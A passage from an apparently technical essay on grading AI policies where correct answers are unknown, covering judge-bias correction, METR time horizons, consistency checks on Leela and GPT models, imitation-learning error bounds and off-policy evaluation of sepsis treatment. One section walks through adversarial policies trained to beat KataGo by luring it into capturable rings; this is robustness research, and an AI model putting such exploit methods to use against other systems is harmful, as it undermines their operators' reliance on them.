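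In the tests by Garg and colleagues, this estimate was off by an average of 4.8 points on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 17.9 points on Amazon product reviews.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a more flexible method that uses many networks. The grader measures how often each pair agrees in the known region and in the unknown region, and fits a line through the results:

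agreement in unknown region = a × (agreement in known region) + b

The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line. For example, if agreement falls from 90% in the known region to 75% in the unknown one for one pair of networks, and from 80% to 55% for another, the line through these points has a = 2 and b = −105 points. A network that is 85% accurate in the known region should then be 65% accurate in the unknown one. Both good and bad networks can be used to find the line.

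*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) explains that agreement follows a line only when accuracy does too, so a grader can check part of the assumption without knowing any correct answers. This pattern was observed in neural networks, but for other types of model, the 2022 paper found that the agreement and accuracy lines can have different slopes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every kind of change.

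Agreement can work well with language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used agreement between answers to set confidence levels on maths problems in some languages, then tested those levels in other languages. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for confidence based on the probabilities the models gave to their own words.

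Shared mistakes remain a problem, sometimes a severe one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. As with expert consensus, grading against the majority would have marked some of the best model's correct answers wrong.

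Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared agreement with correctness, both for repeated answers by one model and for answers by different models. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ranked the answers perfectly by correctness. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent of the leading models, which was overconfident but no more accurate.

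In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models labelled why students went wrong in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.76–0.78, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the labels that human raters settled on after discussion was only 0.52–0.60. Part of the gap may come from doubtful human labels, because before their discussion the raters agreed with each other less than the models did. Even so, a grader who saw only the models' labels would have had too much confidence in them.

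### Correcting a judge with a few labels

Sometimes a grader can get the correct answer for a few states and a cheap judgement for all of them. The judge is now often a language model. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the few correct answers to measure the judge's bias and then removes it. Let y be 1 if the policy's action is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let ŷ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With N judged states and n separate states that have both a verdict and a correct answer, the estimate is

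E ≈ (average of ŷ over the N states) + (average of y − ŷ over the n states)

Suppose a judge marks 10% of 10,000 actions as wrong. Experts then check another 200, chosen at random, and find 32 mistakes. The judge caught 16 of these and wrongly marked two correct actions as mistakes, so it counted 18 mistakes instead of 32, an underestimate of seven percentage points. Adding this to the original 10% gives a corrected error rate of 17%.

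*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any sample sizes. The judge can be as biased as it likes, but the labelled states must be a random sample of the same kinds of state as the others. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance:

Var(ŷ)/N + Var(ŷ − y)/n

When the judge grades many states, the first term is very small and the second depends on how often the judge is wrong. In the example, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 using the 200 expert labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 110 more expert labels.

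Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides. In their experiments, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The method therefore saves the fewest labels on the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

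Without a correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80% of them. Models A and B both get those questions right, and A gets another 5% of the total right while B gets another 10%, so their true accuracies are 85% and 90%. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95% and B scores 90%, because B disagrees with the judge on more of the questions that the judge gets wrong.

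In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested several corrections by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. Two larger language models acted as judges. In maths, the true difference in accuracy was 0.3 percentage points in Gemma's favour. The judges' uncorrected scores put Qwen ahead by about four points. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable, put Qwen ahead by less than one point, and its confidence intervals included the true difference.

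Biology was much harder to judge. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but the uncorrected scores put it about 12 points behind. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead, and three of its four 95% intervals excluded the true value. Both judges led to almost the same overestimate. Since PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled sample when a judge is poor, the sample may have favoured Gemma by chance.

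Fiedler also tested a correction that takes less work, which measures the judge's accuracy on one model's answers and applies it to both models. In biology, this put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind, which was worse than no correction. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, where one judge was barely better than chance.

When a grader has labels only from the known region, the correction assumes that the judge is equally biased in both regions. But the judge may well be less reliable on states where answers are hard to get. Labeling a random sample of states from the unknown region would avoid this problem, but it requires an oracle that can at least sometimes answer there.

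### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The best-known extrapolation of AI performance uses the time a task takes a person as its measure of difficulty. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives AI agents a set of tasks and fits each agent's success rate against human completion time. The fitted curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A separate figure, the 80% horizon, comes from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data as they stood on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. METR had last logged an update in May, so models released after that are missing.

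| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. The size of its apparent lead therefore depends on how much failure the user can accept.

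The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that k is about 0.6. The curve then predicts a 33% success rate on a task that takes a person 40 hours. Moving the 50% horizon to either end of its interval, with the same k, changes this to 23% or 56%. The curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so it is weak evidence about the model's reliability on very short tasks.

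The human times are also uncertain. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are averages over the people who succeeded, except for some tasks where METR uses experts' estimates. METR thinks the times are probably too long, because its testers know less about each task's background than a professional would in their own job. If so, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to less than 12 hours of such a professional's work. Leaving out people who failed could instead make the times too short, if those people would have needed longer. People also often misread the horizon as the length of time an agent can work on its own.

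As models improve, they solve most of the tasks in METR's collection, leaving few hard enough to show where success falls off. METR (2026) reported that this makes the results more sensitive to how it analyses the data. For example, correcting a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that restrains the fitted curve, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

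The estimates have held up better when the tasks changed. In January, METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task collection and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. This suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but it doesn't test the curve on tasks longer than those in the collection. A grader could hide the longest tasks and predict the success rate on them, as in step 3, but the collection has so few long tasks that the result would be imprecise. Checking predictions for 40-hour tasks would require more tasks of that length, people to complete them, and a reliable way to grade the results.

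## Finding errors where no answer is known

Every method so far for estimating e_U relies on an assumption about the ungraded states. A grader can sometimes do without one, because showing that a policy is wrong doesn't always require knowing the correct behavior.

Nobody knows which side wins a full game of Go with perfect play. But Haque and colleagues point out that when strong Go and chess programs play against themselves, each side wins some of the games. Perfect players would get the same result in every game. Suppose Black wins 45 of 100 games and White wins 55. If perfect play leads to a White win, White made a mistake in each of the 45 games it lost. If it leads to a Black win, Black made a mistake in each of the 55 games it lost, and if it leads to a draw, the loser made a mistake in all 100. At least 45 games therefore contain a mistake, although nobody can say which move it was.

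Proofs of this kind set a lower limit on the error rate. If they show that at least a share ℓ of the ungraded decisions are wrong, the worst-case range becomes

q·e_K + (1 − q)·ℓ ≤ E ≤ q·e_K + (1 − q)

The earlier policy makes 20% of its decisions in the known region and errs on 1% of them, so its overall error rate is between 0.2% and 80.2%. If a grader proves that at least 1.5% of its other decisions are wrong, the lower bound rises to 1.4%. The upper bound stays the same, because a decision that nobody has proved wrong may still be wrong. An expert who can rule out a proposed answer without knowing the correct one can also raise the lower bound but not reduce the upper bound.

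### Answers that contradict each other

Software testers often can't say what a program should output, so they use *metamorphic testing*, which compares outputs with each other. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, describes the method. The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should be related, then repeatedly transforms the first input to produce more test inputs.

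Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to models that may be better than any human grader. Let P be a relation between inputs that a person can check, and let Q be a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. A model f is *consistent* if, for all inputs,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A team's chance of winning a tournament can't be higher than its chance of reaching the final. If a forecaster's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the grader can't tell which. A single violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but for most rules of this kind, it is impractical to prove that a model is consistent.

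Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, which scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), using 400 search steps. They compared its scores for positions that should have the same value:

- **Mirrored positions:** White and Black swap places, and the other player is to move.
- **Forced moves:** the player has only one legal move, so playing it can't change the value.
- **Recommended moves:** Leela plays the move it considers best, which should also preserve the value.
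- **Rotated or reflected boards:** without pawns or castling, the board's orientation doesn't matter.

They ran each of the first three checks on 400,000 positions from a database of games. For the fourth, they generated 200,000 positions, turned each one seven ways and recorded the largest gap between its scores. The table shows how often the gap exceeded a given size.

| Check | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
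|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored positions | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotated or reflected boards | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

If two positions have the same value but their scores differ by 0.5, at least one score is off by 0.25 or more. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

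Contradictions between evaluations put a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 separate pairs of positions and finds that the two evaluations contradict each other in 30 pairs. At least one evaluation in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 30 of the 2,000 evaluations, or 1.5%, are wrong. The true rate could be far higher, because both evaluations in a contradictory pair may be wrong, and evaluations that agree may be wrong too.

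The divisor depends on how many evaluations each comparison includes. A rotated board has eight versions, and one bad score among them is enough to produce a large gap, so the 6.1% in the table means that at least about 0.8% of Leela's scores were off by more than 0.05. Each recommended-move comparison has only two evaluations, so the 2.6% there implies a higher minimum of about 1.3%, provided no position appears in two pairs.

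These limits cover all the positions in the comparison, including ones the policy might never reach. If all the bad scores were for rotated boards that don't arise in play, Leela's scores could still be correct in every position it visits. A bad score also doesn't always lead to a bad move, because a program can underrate a winning position and still play the winning move. Different moves in mirrored positions don't prove a mistake either, since both may be correct.

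A policy can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that scores every position as 0 passes all four checks, and a forecaster who always answers 50% never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen.

Passing one consistency check may be little evidence that a model will pass another. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't. For 10.9% of the questions, the two answers added up to a total more than 20 points away from 100%. Instructing the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. However, the share of questions where rewording changed the answer by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise was only five questions out of 104 and may be due to chance, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction had reduced the other.

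Consistency checks also work where past decisions kept outcomes from being observed, as with bail. Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to a defendant but granted it when the same defendant had a worse record. If a worse record should never help a defendant, at least one decision in each of these cases is wrong, whatever the defendant would have done after release.

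A grader can find more contradictions by searching for them. With 1,600 search steps, Leela's scores differed by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of the randomly generated positions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to increase the difference, raised this to between 0.08% and 0.2%. The algorithm found more errors, but its higher rates can't be used to estimate how often Leela errs in play, because it chose positions for their large differences.

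### Solving a harder state but failing an easier one

A car may be in a position where no driver could avoid a crash, so a tester who counts every crash as an error will overcount the policy's errors. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) identify avoidable failures by comparing states. State t *relaxes* state s if any policy that succeeds from s could be adapted to succeed from t.

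In one test game, a car drives through traffic on a two-lane highway. Removing another car relaxes the state, because any moves that avoided a crash before will still avoid one. If the policy gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable.

When chance plays a part, let F(s) be the policy's probability of failing from s, and F\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If t relaxes s and the policy fails more often from t, then

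F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s) ≤ F(s) < F(t)

The first step holds because t is at least as easy as s, and the second because no policy can do better than the best one. The policy therefore fails from t more often than the best policy would.

Estimating F takes many runs. Eniser and colleagues also used a faster test that compares single runs with the same random seed, which fixes the chance events. This test gives weaker evidence, because an action that leads to a crash under one seed may still be the best choice on average.

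The researchers tried up to 500 altered versions of each test state in three games and found thousands of distinct bugs in well-trained policies. That number isn't an error rate, because they generated the test states with random walks and kept a varied selection, regardless of how often the policy would visit each one. The test also needs a success to compare with each failure, so it would find no bugs in a policy that crashed from every state.

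Eniser and colleagues designed the easier and harder states by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automated this step for classical planning, where the outcome of each action is certain. The automated tests found bugs much faster than tests that search for a better plan, and combining the two almost always worked best.

Comparing a policy with another policy can reveal errors even where the best plan is unknown. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) uses versions of the policy saved during its training. If any version finds a better plan from some state, the final policy's plan from that state can't be the best. The method can also switch between versions partway through a plan, so a version that never reaches the goal may still contribute a better stretch.

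Bounds on the best possible result can show either that a policy made an error or that it didn't. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) studies tests based on both optimistic and pessimistic bounds. Suppose a policy reaches its goal in 12 steps. A known route of 10 steps proves that the policy's route is not optimal, while a proof that no route takes fewer than 12 shows that it is. That proof also supplies the missing answer, so the state then belongs to the known region. Without such a proof, failing to find a shorter route doesn't show that none exists.

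### Opponents trained to find mistakes

In a game, a grader can look for mistakes by training an opponent to exploit them. A loss proves a mistake only if the policy didn't start from a lost position. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's leading Go player, beat KataGo by 4½ points in the second game of a match, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, so KataGo might have lost even with perfect play. KataGo's win in the first game, with the same handicap, is much better evidence that Shin made mistakes.

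*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The first network trained this way won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained another network.

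The new opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is estimated to be much stronger than the best human players. It won even without the added rule. At ten million visits per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Many of these losses must involve mistakes. KataGo won only 27 of the 1,000 games, so if it played half of them with each colour, it lost at least 473 with each. Whichever colour should win with perfect play, KataGo therefore lost at least 473 games that it started from a winning position.

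Yet amateurs can beat this opponent. Since KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, no single rating scale can predict all these results.

Ordinary play had not exposed the weakness. Players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. If such rings appeared in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every time, it would lose 0.01% of its ordinary games this way, too few to notice in match results. But it would lose almost every game against an opponent who could create such a ring. KataGo's low error rate in ordinary games would still be correct, but only for the positions that ordinary opponents reach.

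For the same reason, the 97.3% gives a lower limit on KataGo's *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond the result of perfect play, and not an estimate of how often KataGo errs in ordinary play. A policy's own moves can also hide its mistakes. *Impartial Games* notes that on some Nim boards, a network can steer a winning game towards positions that don't require precise evaluation.

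Testing a repaired program against the old attack can give a misleadingly good grade. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the ring attack. By May 2023, a new KataGo network won all 50 test games against the original opponent with only 32 visits per move. After more training, however, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now used 4,096 visits per move.

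*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences at 65,536 visits per move. KataGo's network from May 2024, which had trained on many more attack positions, lost 56% of its games to a newly trained opponent. A network trained for nine rounds against successive attackers lost 42% of its games to the next attacker. The researchers also built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and it lost 78%.

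A low win rate can reflect a weak attacker rather than a safe policy. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the network that had completed the nine rounds, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. A different attacker won 42% at 65,536 visits. A grader who had tested only the weaker attacker might have considered the network almost safe.

Newer versions of KataGo need their own tests. In August 2026 KataGo's training project began switching its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger than the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues' result is for a separate, weaker transformer program, so it doesn't show how often the new networks would lose. The project's ratings don't show this either, because they come from about 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, and those games won't reveal a shared weakness if none of the networks exploits it.

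### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Contradictions, avoidable crashes and lost games show that errors exist, but not how many remain. Two checkers who work separately can estimate that number using *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose checker A finds 40 errors in a policy's decisions and checker B finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. A has therefore found 12 of B's 30 errors, or 40%. If A is equally likely to find an error whether or not B found it, A has found about 40% of all the errors. Since A found 40, there are about 100 in total. In general, if the checkers find n_A and n_B errors and share m of them,

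total errors ≈ n_A × n_B / m

Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 133 with 9 shared errors instead of 12, and 80 with 15.

The estimate is too low when both checkers miss the same errors. Suppose the policy made 200 errors, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. A finds 40% of the obvious ones and B independently finds 30% of them, but neither finds any subtle ones. On average, A finds 40, B finds 30 and they share 12, as before. The estimate is still 100, and the grader cannot tell from the three counts that it leaves out every subtle error.

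Two language models may well have this problem, since different models often make the same mistakes, as they did in the test on Colombian law. The estimate can also be too high if the checkers specialise in different kinds of error, because they will then find fewer of the same errors than independent checkers would.

False alarms also bias the estimate. If 10 of A's 40 finds were correct decisions, and B flagged none of those 10, the estimate should have been 30 × 30 / 12 = 75 rather than 100. Someone therefore has to confirm each find, and in the unknown region this is possible only for errors that a person or program can prove. The estimate may therefore cover only provable errors.

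A grader with only one checker can estimate how many errors the checker misses by planting known errors. Suppose the grader replaces 50 of a policy's decisions with wrong ones, and the checker finds 40 of them along with 24 of the policy's own errors. If the checker finds both kinds equally often, it has found 80% of the policy's own errors, so the policy made about 30 and the checker missed about 6. But if the checker finds only 30% of the policy's own errors, the policy made 80 and the checker missed 56.

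Planted errors are probably easier to find than a policy's own errors, because the grader has to know that they are wrong. Where correct behaviour is unknown, the grader therefore tends to plant blatant mistakes, such as leaving a queen where the opponent can take it for nothing. A good policy's own errors are actions that it rated highly, and they may look just as reasonable to a checker. Before anyone discovered that the Go program KataGo makes mistakes in positions involving a ring of stones, a grader would have had no reason to plant one there.

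Planted errors might be more realistic if they were copied from proven mistakes by earlier versions of the policy, since those mistakes came from the same kind of training. They would still leave out mistakes that nobody can yet recognise.

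## When the policy's own actions decide which states it reaches

Capture-recapture assumes that checkers are searching a fixed set of the policy's decisions. But in a game, a course of treatment or a long task, each action affects which state comes next, so policies that act differently reach different states.

Coverage depends on the policy as well as the oracle, because the policy's actions decide which states it reaches. Suppose a policy starts in the known region, has a 2% chance of leaving it at each step and never returns. The chance that it is still inside after 50 steps is 0.98^50, or 36%. In runs of 500 steps, it would make about 10% of its decisions inside the known region on average. With the same oracle, a policy with a 1% chance of leaving at each step would make about 20% of its decisions there.

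In chess, captures only remove pieces, so a game that reaches the tablebases never leaves them. In most other domains, a policy can leave the region where correct behavior is known. For example, a policy that gives a patient an unusual dose may cause a condition that doctors have rarely recorded. A tablebase value also accounts for everything that can follow a move, whereas an expert's label usually gives only the action the expert would have taken, not the later consequences of a different one.

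### How small errors compound

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats every recorded state as a separate example. A grader can measure ε, the share of the expert's states in which the policy acts differently from the expert. But the policy may reach states that the expert did not.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result on how much this can matter. If a run has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the argument is short:

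1. Until the policy first departs from the expert, it visits the states the expert would have visited. The chance that it first departs at step t is therefore at most ε_t, its error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. After that, it may be in states where nobody has graded it. At worst it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T). The average of these error rates is ε, so their sum is Tε and the limit is T²ε.

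Suppose ε is 1% and a run has 50 steps. If the policy never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong, it averages 10.9 errors per run, or 22% of its decisions. In runs of 100 steps, it averages 37.

If the grader measures ε on the states that the policy reaches, the expected number of errors is Tε, or 0.5 in 50 steps. For other costs, Ross and colleagues give a limit of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A car that drifts slightly out of its lane can steer back, so u is small. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be close to T, and the limit is again about T²ε.

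Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks an expert what to do in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. This requires an expert who can answer in any state the policy reaches. A grader whose oracle covers only some states can't use it to check the policy's actions in the others.

### When the cost grows more slowly, or faster

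Some problems reach the quadratic limit, so no better limit can be proved from ε alone. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning can do better than the limit suggests. They assume that the set of policies the learner can choose from includes the expert's, and that training uses a standard loss based on the logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the policy uses the same network at every step, the limit on the reward lost relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T for a given number of demonstrations. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the limit doesn't grow with T.

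They analyze whole runs instead of single steps, and a grader can do the same. Let δ be the share of the expert's runs in which a deterministic policy would depart from the expert at least once. The policy departs in the same share of its own runs, so its expected extra cost is at most δT. If ε is 1% and errors are spread independently over 50 steps, δ is 39% and the limit is about 20. If all the errors fall in one run out of a hundred, δ is 1% and the limit is 0.5. The demonstrations are enough to distinguish these two policies, even though they have the same ε.

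In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker, the copied policy's shortfall didn't increase with longer runs. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the shortfall grew strongly with run length in tasks where the policy sees only part of the state. Its experiments suggest that this happened mainly because the policy could not represent the expert's behaviour, rather than because there were too few demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if the recorded expert actions are noisy, any method that learns only from recordings can need exponentially more data as runs get longer.

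A robot's error can exceed the quadratic limit because its actions are quantities such as joint angles. A copied action is usually slightly off rather than right or wrong, and each deviation can make later ones larger. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error grows as 2^T, a factor of about a million over 20 steps. If the policy instead accurately predicts k actions at a time, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k), which is about 1,300 over 20 steps when k is 5.

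Another remedy is for the policy to stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider a policy that must act in a different environment from the one where an expert demonstrated the task. Their method finds policies that agree with every demonstration, runs one of them and uses a few others as *validators*. The policy stops at the first state where a validator would act differently, because the demonstrations no longer determine what to do there.

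Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in the original environment and, in the new one, will do almost as well as the expert until it stops. The learner needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions there. The number of validators doesn't have to grow with the length of the run. The guarantee covers only the part of the run before the policy stops, so a policy that stops at the first step satisfies it without doing anything useful.

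### Grading a policy on someone else's records

Often nobody can let the policy act at all, because a bad action could kill a patient. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a policy would do from records made while another policy was acting. The standard method extends the weighting of labels to whole sequences:

1. Collect complete sequences of states and actions, with the total reward G of each.
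2. For each recorded action, find the probability that the recorded policy would take it. Nobody knows this probability for doctors, so researchers estimate it with a model.
3. Divide the graded policy's probability of taking the same action by that number.
4. Multiply these ratios over the whole sequence to get its *importance weight*, w.
5. Average w × G over all the sequences.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences. This adds some bias but makes the estimate far more stable.

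Suppose doctors choose between drugs A and B by tossing a coin, and the graded policy always gives A. Each recorded dose of A has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, and each dose of B has a ratio of 0. Over 20 steps, only about one patient in a million receives A every time, and that patient's record has a weight of 2^20, or about one million. The estimate is right on average, but a hospital with 10,000 records would probably have none it could use.

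The *effective sample size* shows how much of the data an estimate really uses:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of sequences. If 99 sequences have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is 3.9.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, show how quickly the effective sample size falls as sequences get longer. When the one-step ratios are independent, the average squared weight over T steps is the one-step average raised to the power T. Suppose the graded policy gives drug A 60% of the time and the recorded policy gave it 50% of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04. A thousand sequences are then worth about 460 after 20 steps but only 20 after 100 steps, so even a policy that differs slightly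 from the recorded one becomes hard to grade over long sequences.

Researchers can instead fit a model that predicts the reward of each action and average its predictions for the actions the graded policy would take. This has no large weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the grade. A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. For one-step decisions, it is

average of [model's prediction for the graded policy + w × (actual reward − model's prediction for the recorded action)]

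If the model predicts a 70% recovery rate under the graded policy and the weighted errors average −5 points, the estimate is 65%. This correction works like the one for a biased judge. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Versions for sequences of actions apply a similar correction at each step.

Chen and colleagues also describe methods that avoid the long product by using the ratio of how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. These ratios don't grow with the length of the run. But the methods give only long-run averages, and they still require the recorded policy to have visited the states that matter.

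### Actions that nobody took

All these weights require *overlap*, which is positivity applied to actions. The recorded policy must sometimes take every action that the graded policy might take. If it never takes one of those actions at some step, the records contain no sequence that includes that action at that step. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a noise problem. Researchers often cap large weights to reduce an estimate's variance, but capping doesn't provide the missing outcomes.

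*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies missing overlap in one-step decisions, such as which product to recommend. Weighting in effect gives a reward of zero to every unsupported action, meaning one that the recorded policy never takes. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. Suppose the bad policy chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time and each of them earns −1. Weighting leaves out this −0.6, so the bad policy also appears to earn −0.1, however many records there are.

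They compared three responses:

- **Restrict the actions.** The policy may take only actions that the recorded policy sometimes took in that situation. This removes the bias but can rule out the best action. The system also has to work out what the recorded policy would have done each time it acts.
- **Extrapolate the rewards.** A cautious researcher gives each unsupported action the lowest possible reward. Another option is to predict its reward with a model fitted to the actions that people did take.
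- **Restrict the policies.** A policy may take unsupported actions, but only in a limited share κ of its decisions.

A researcher can check the limit κ without listing the missing actions, because the expected average weight is 1 minus the share of unsupported choices. If the average weight over many records is 0.85, the policy chooses unsupported actions about 15% of the time.

Sachdeva and colleagues trained policies on records derived from image-classification and credit-card data, and held back the full answers for testing. Restricting the actions worked poorly, probably because it removed many of the best ones. Restricting the policies and doubly robust estimation both did well, but doubly robust estimation became much less accurate when its reward model had too few input features. Restricting the policies avoided this problem because it uses no reward model. Sachdeva and colleagues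 recommend restricting the policies.

This is advice for choosing a policy. A grader can't restrict a finished policy without turning it into a different one, so they must either extrapolate or report a range, such as Khan and colleagues' bounds.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses earlier information to restore overlap. Suppose doctors never give a drug to patients whose blood pressure is low today. Among patients with the same reading yesterday, some have low pressure today and others don't, so some received the drug. Tamano computes the weights from yesterday's reading and uses a model to account for today's. The estimate is right on average if, among patients with the same reading yesterday and the same treatment, the model's error doesn't depend on today's reading. The records can't show whether this holds for patients with low pressure today, because none of them received the drug.

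### Sepsis policies graded on hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses over several days. In 2018, a paper in *Nature Medicine* introduced the AI Clinician, a policy learned from hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality was significantly lower among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician suggested.

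Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how little such records can establish. They trained a sepsis policy on records from 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 dose combinations. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

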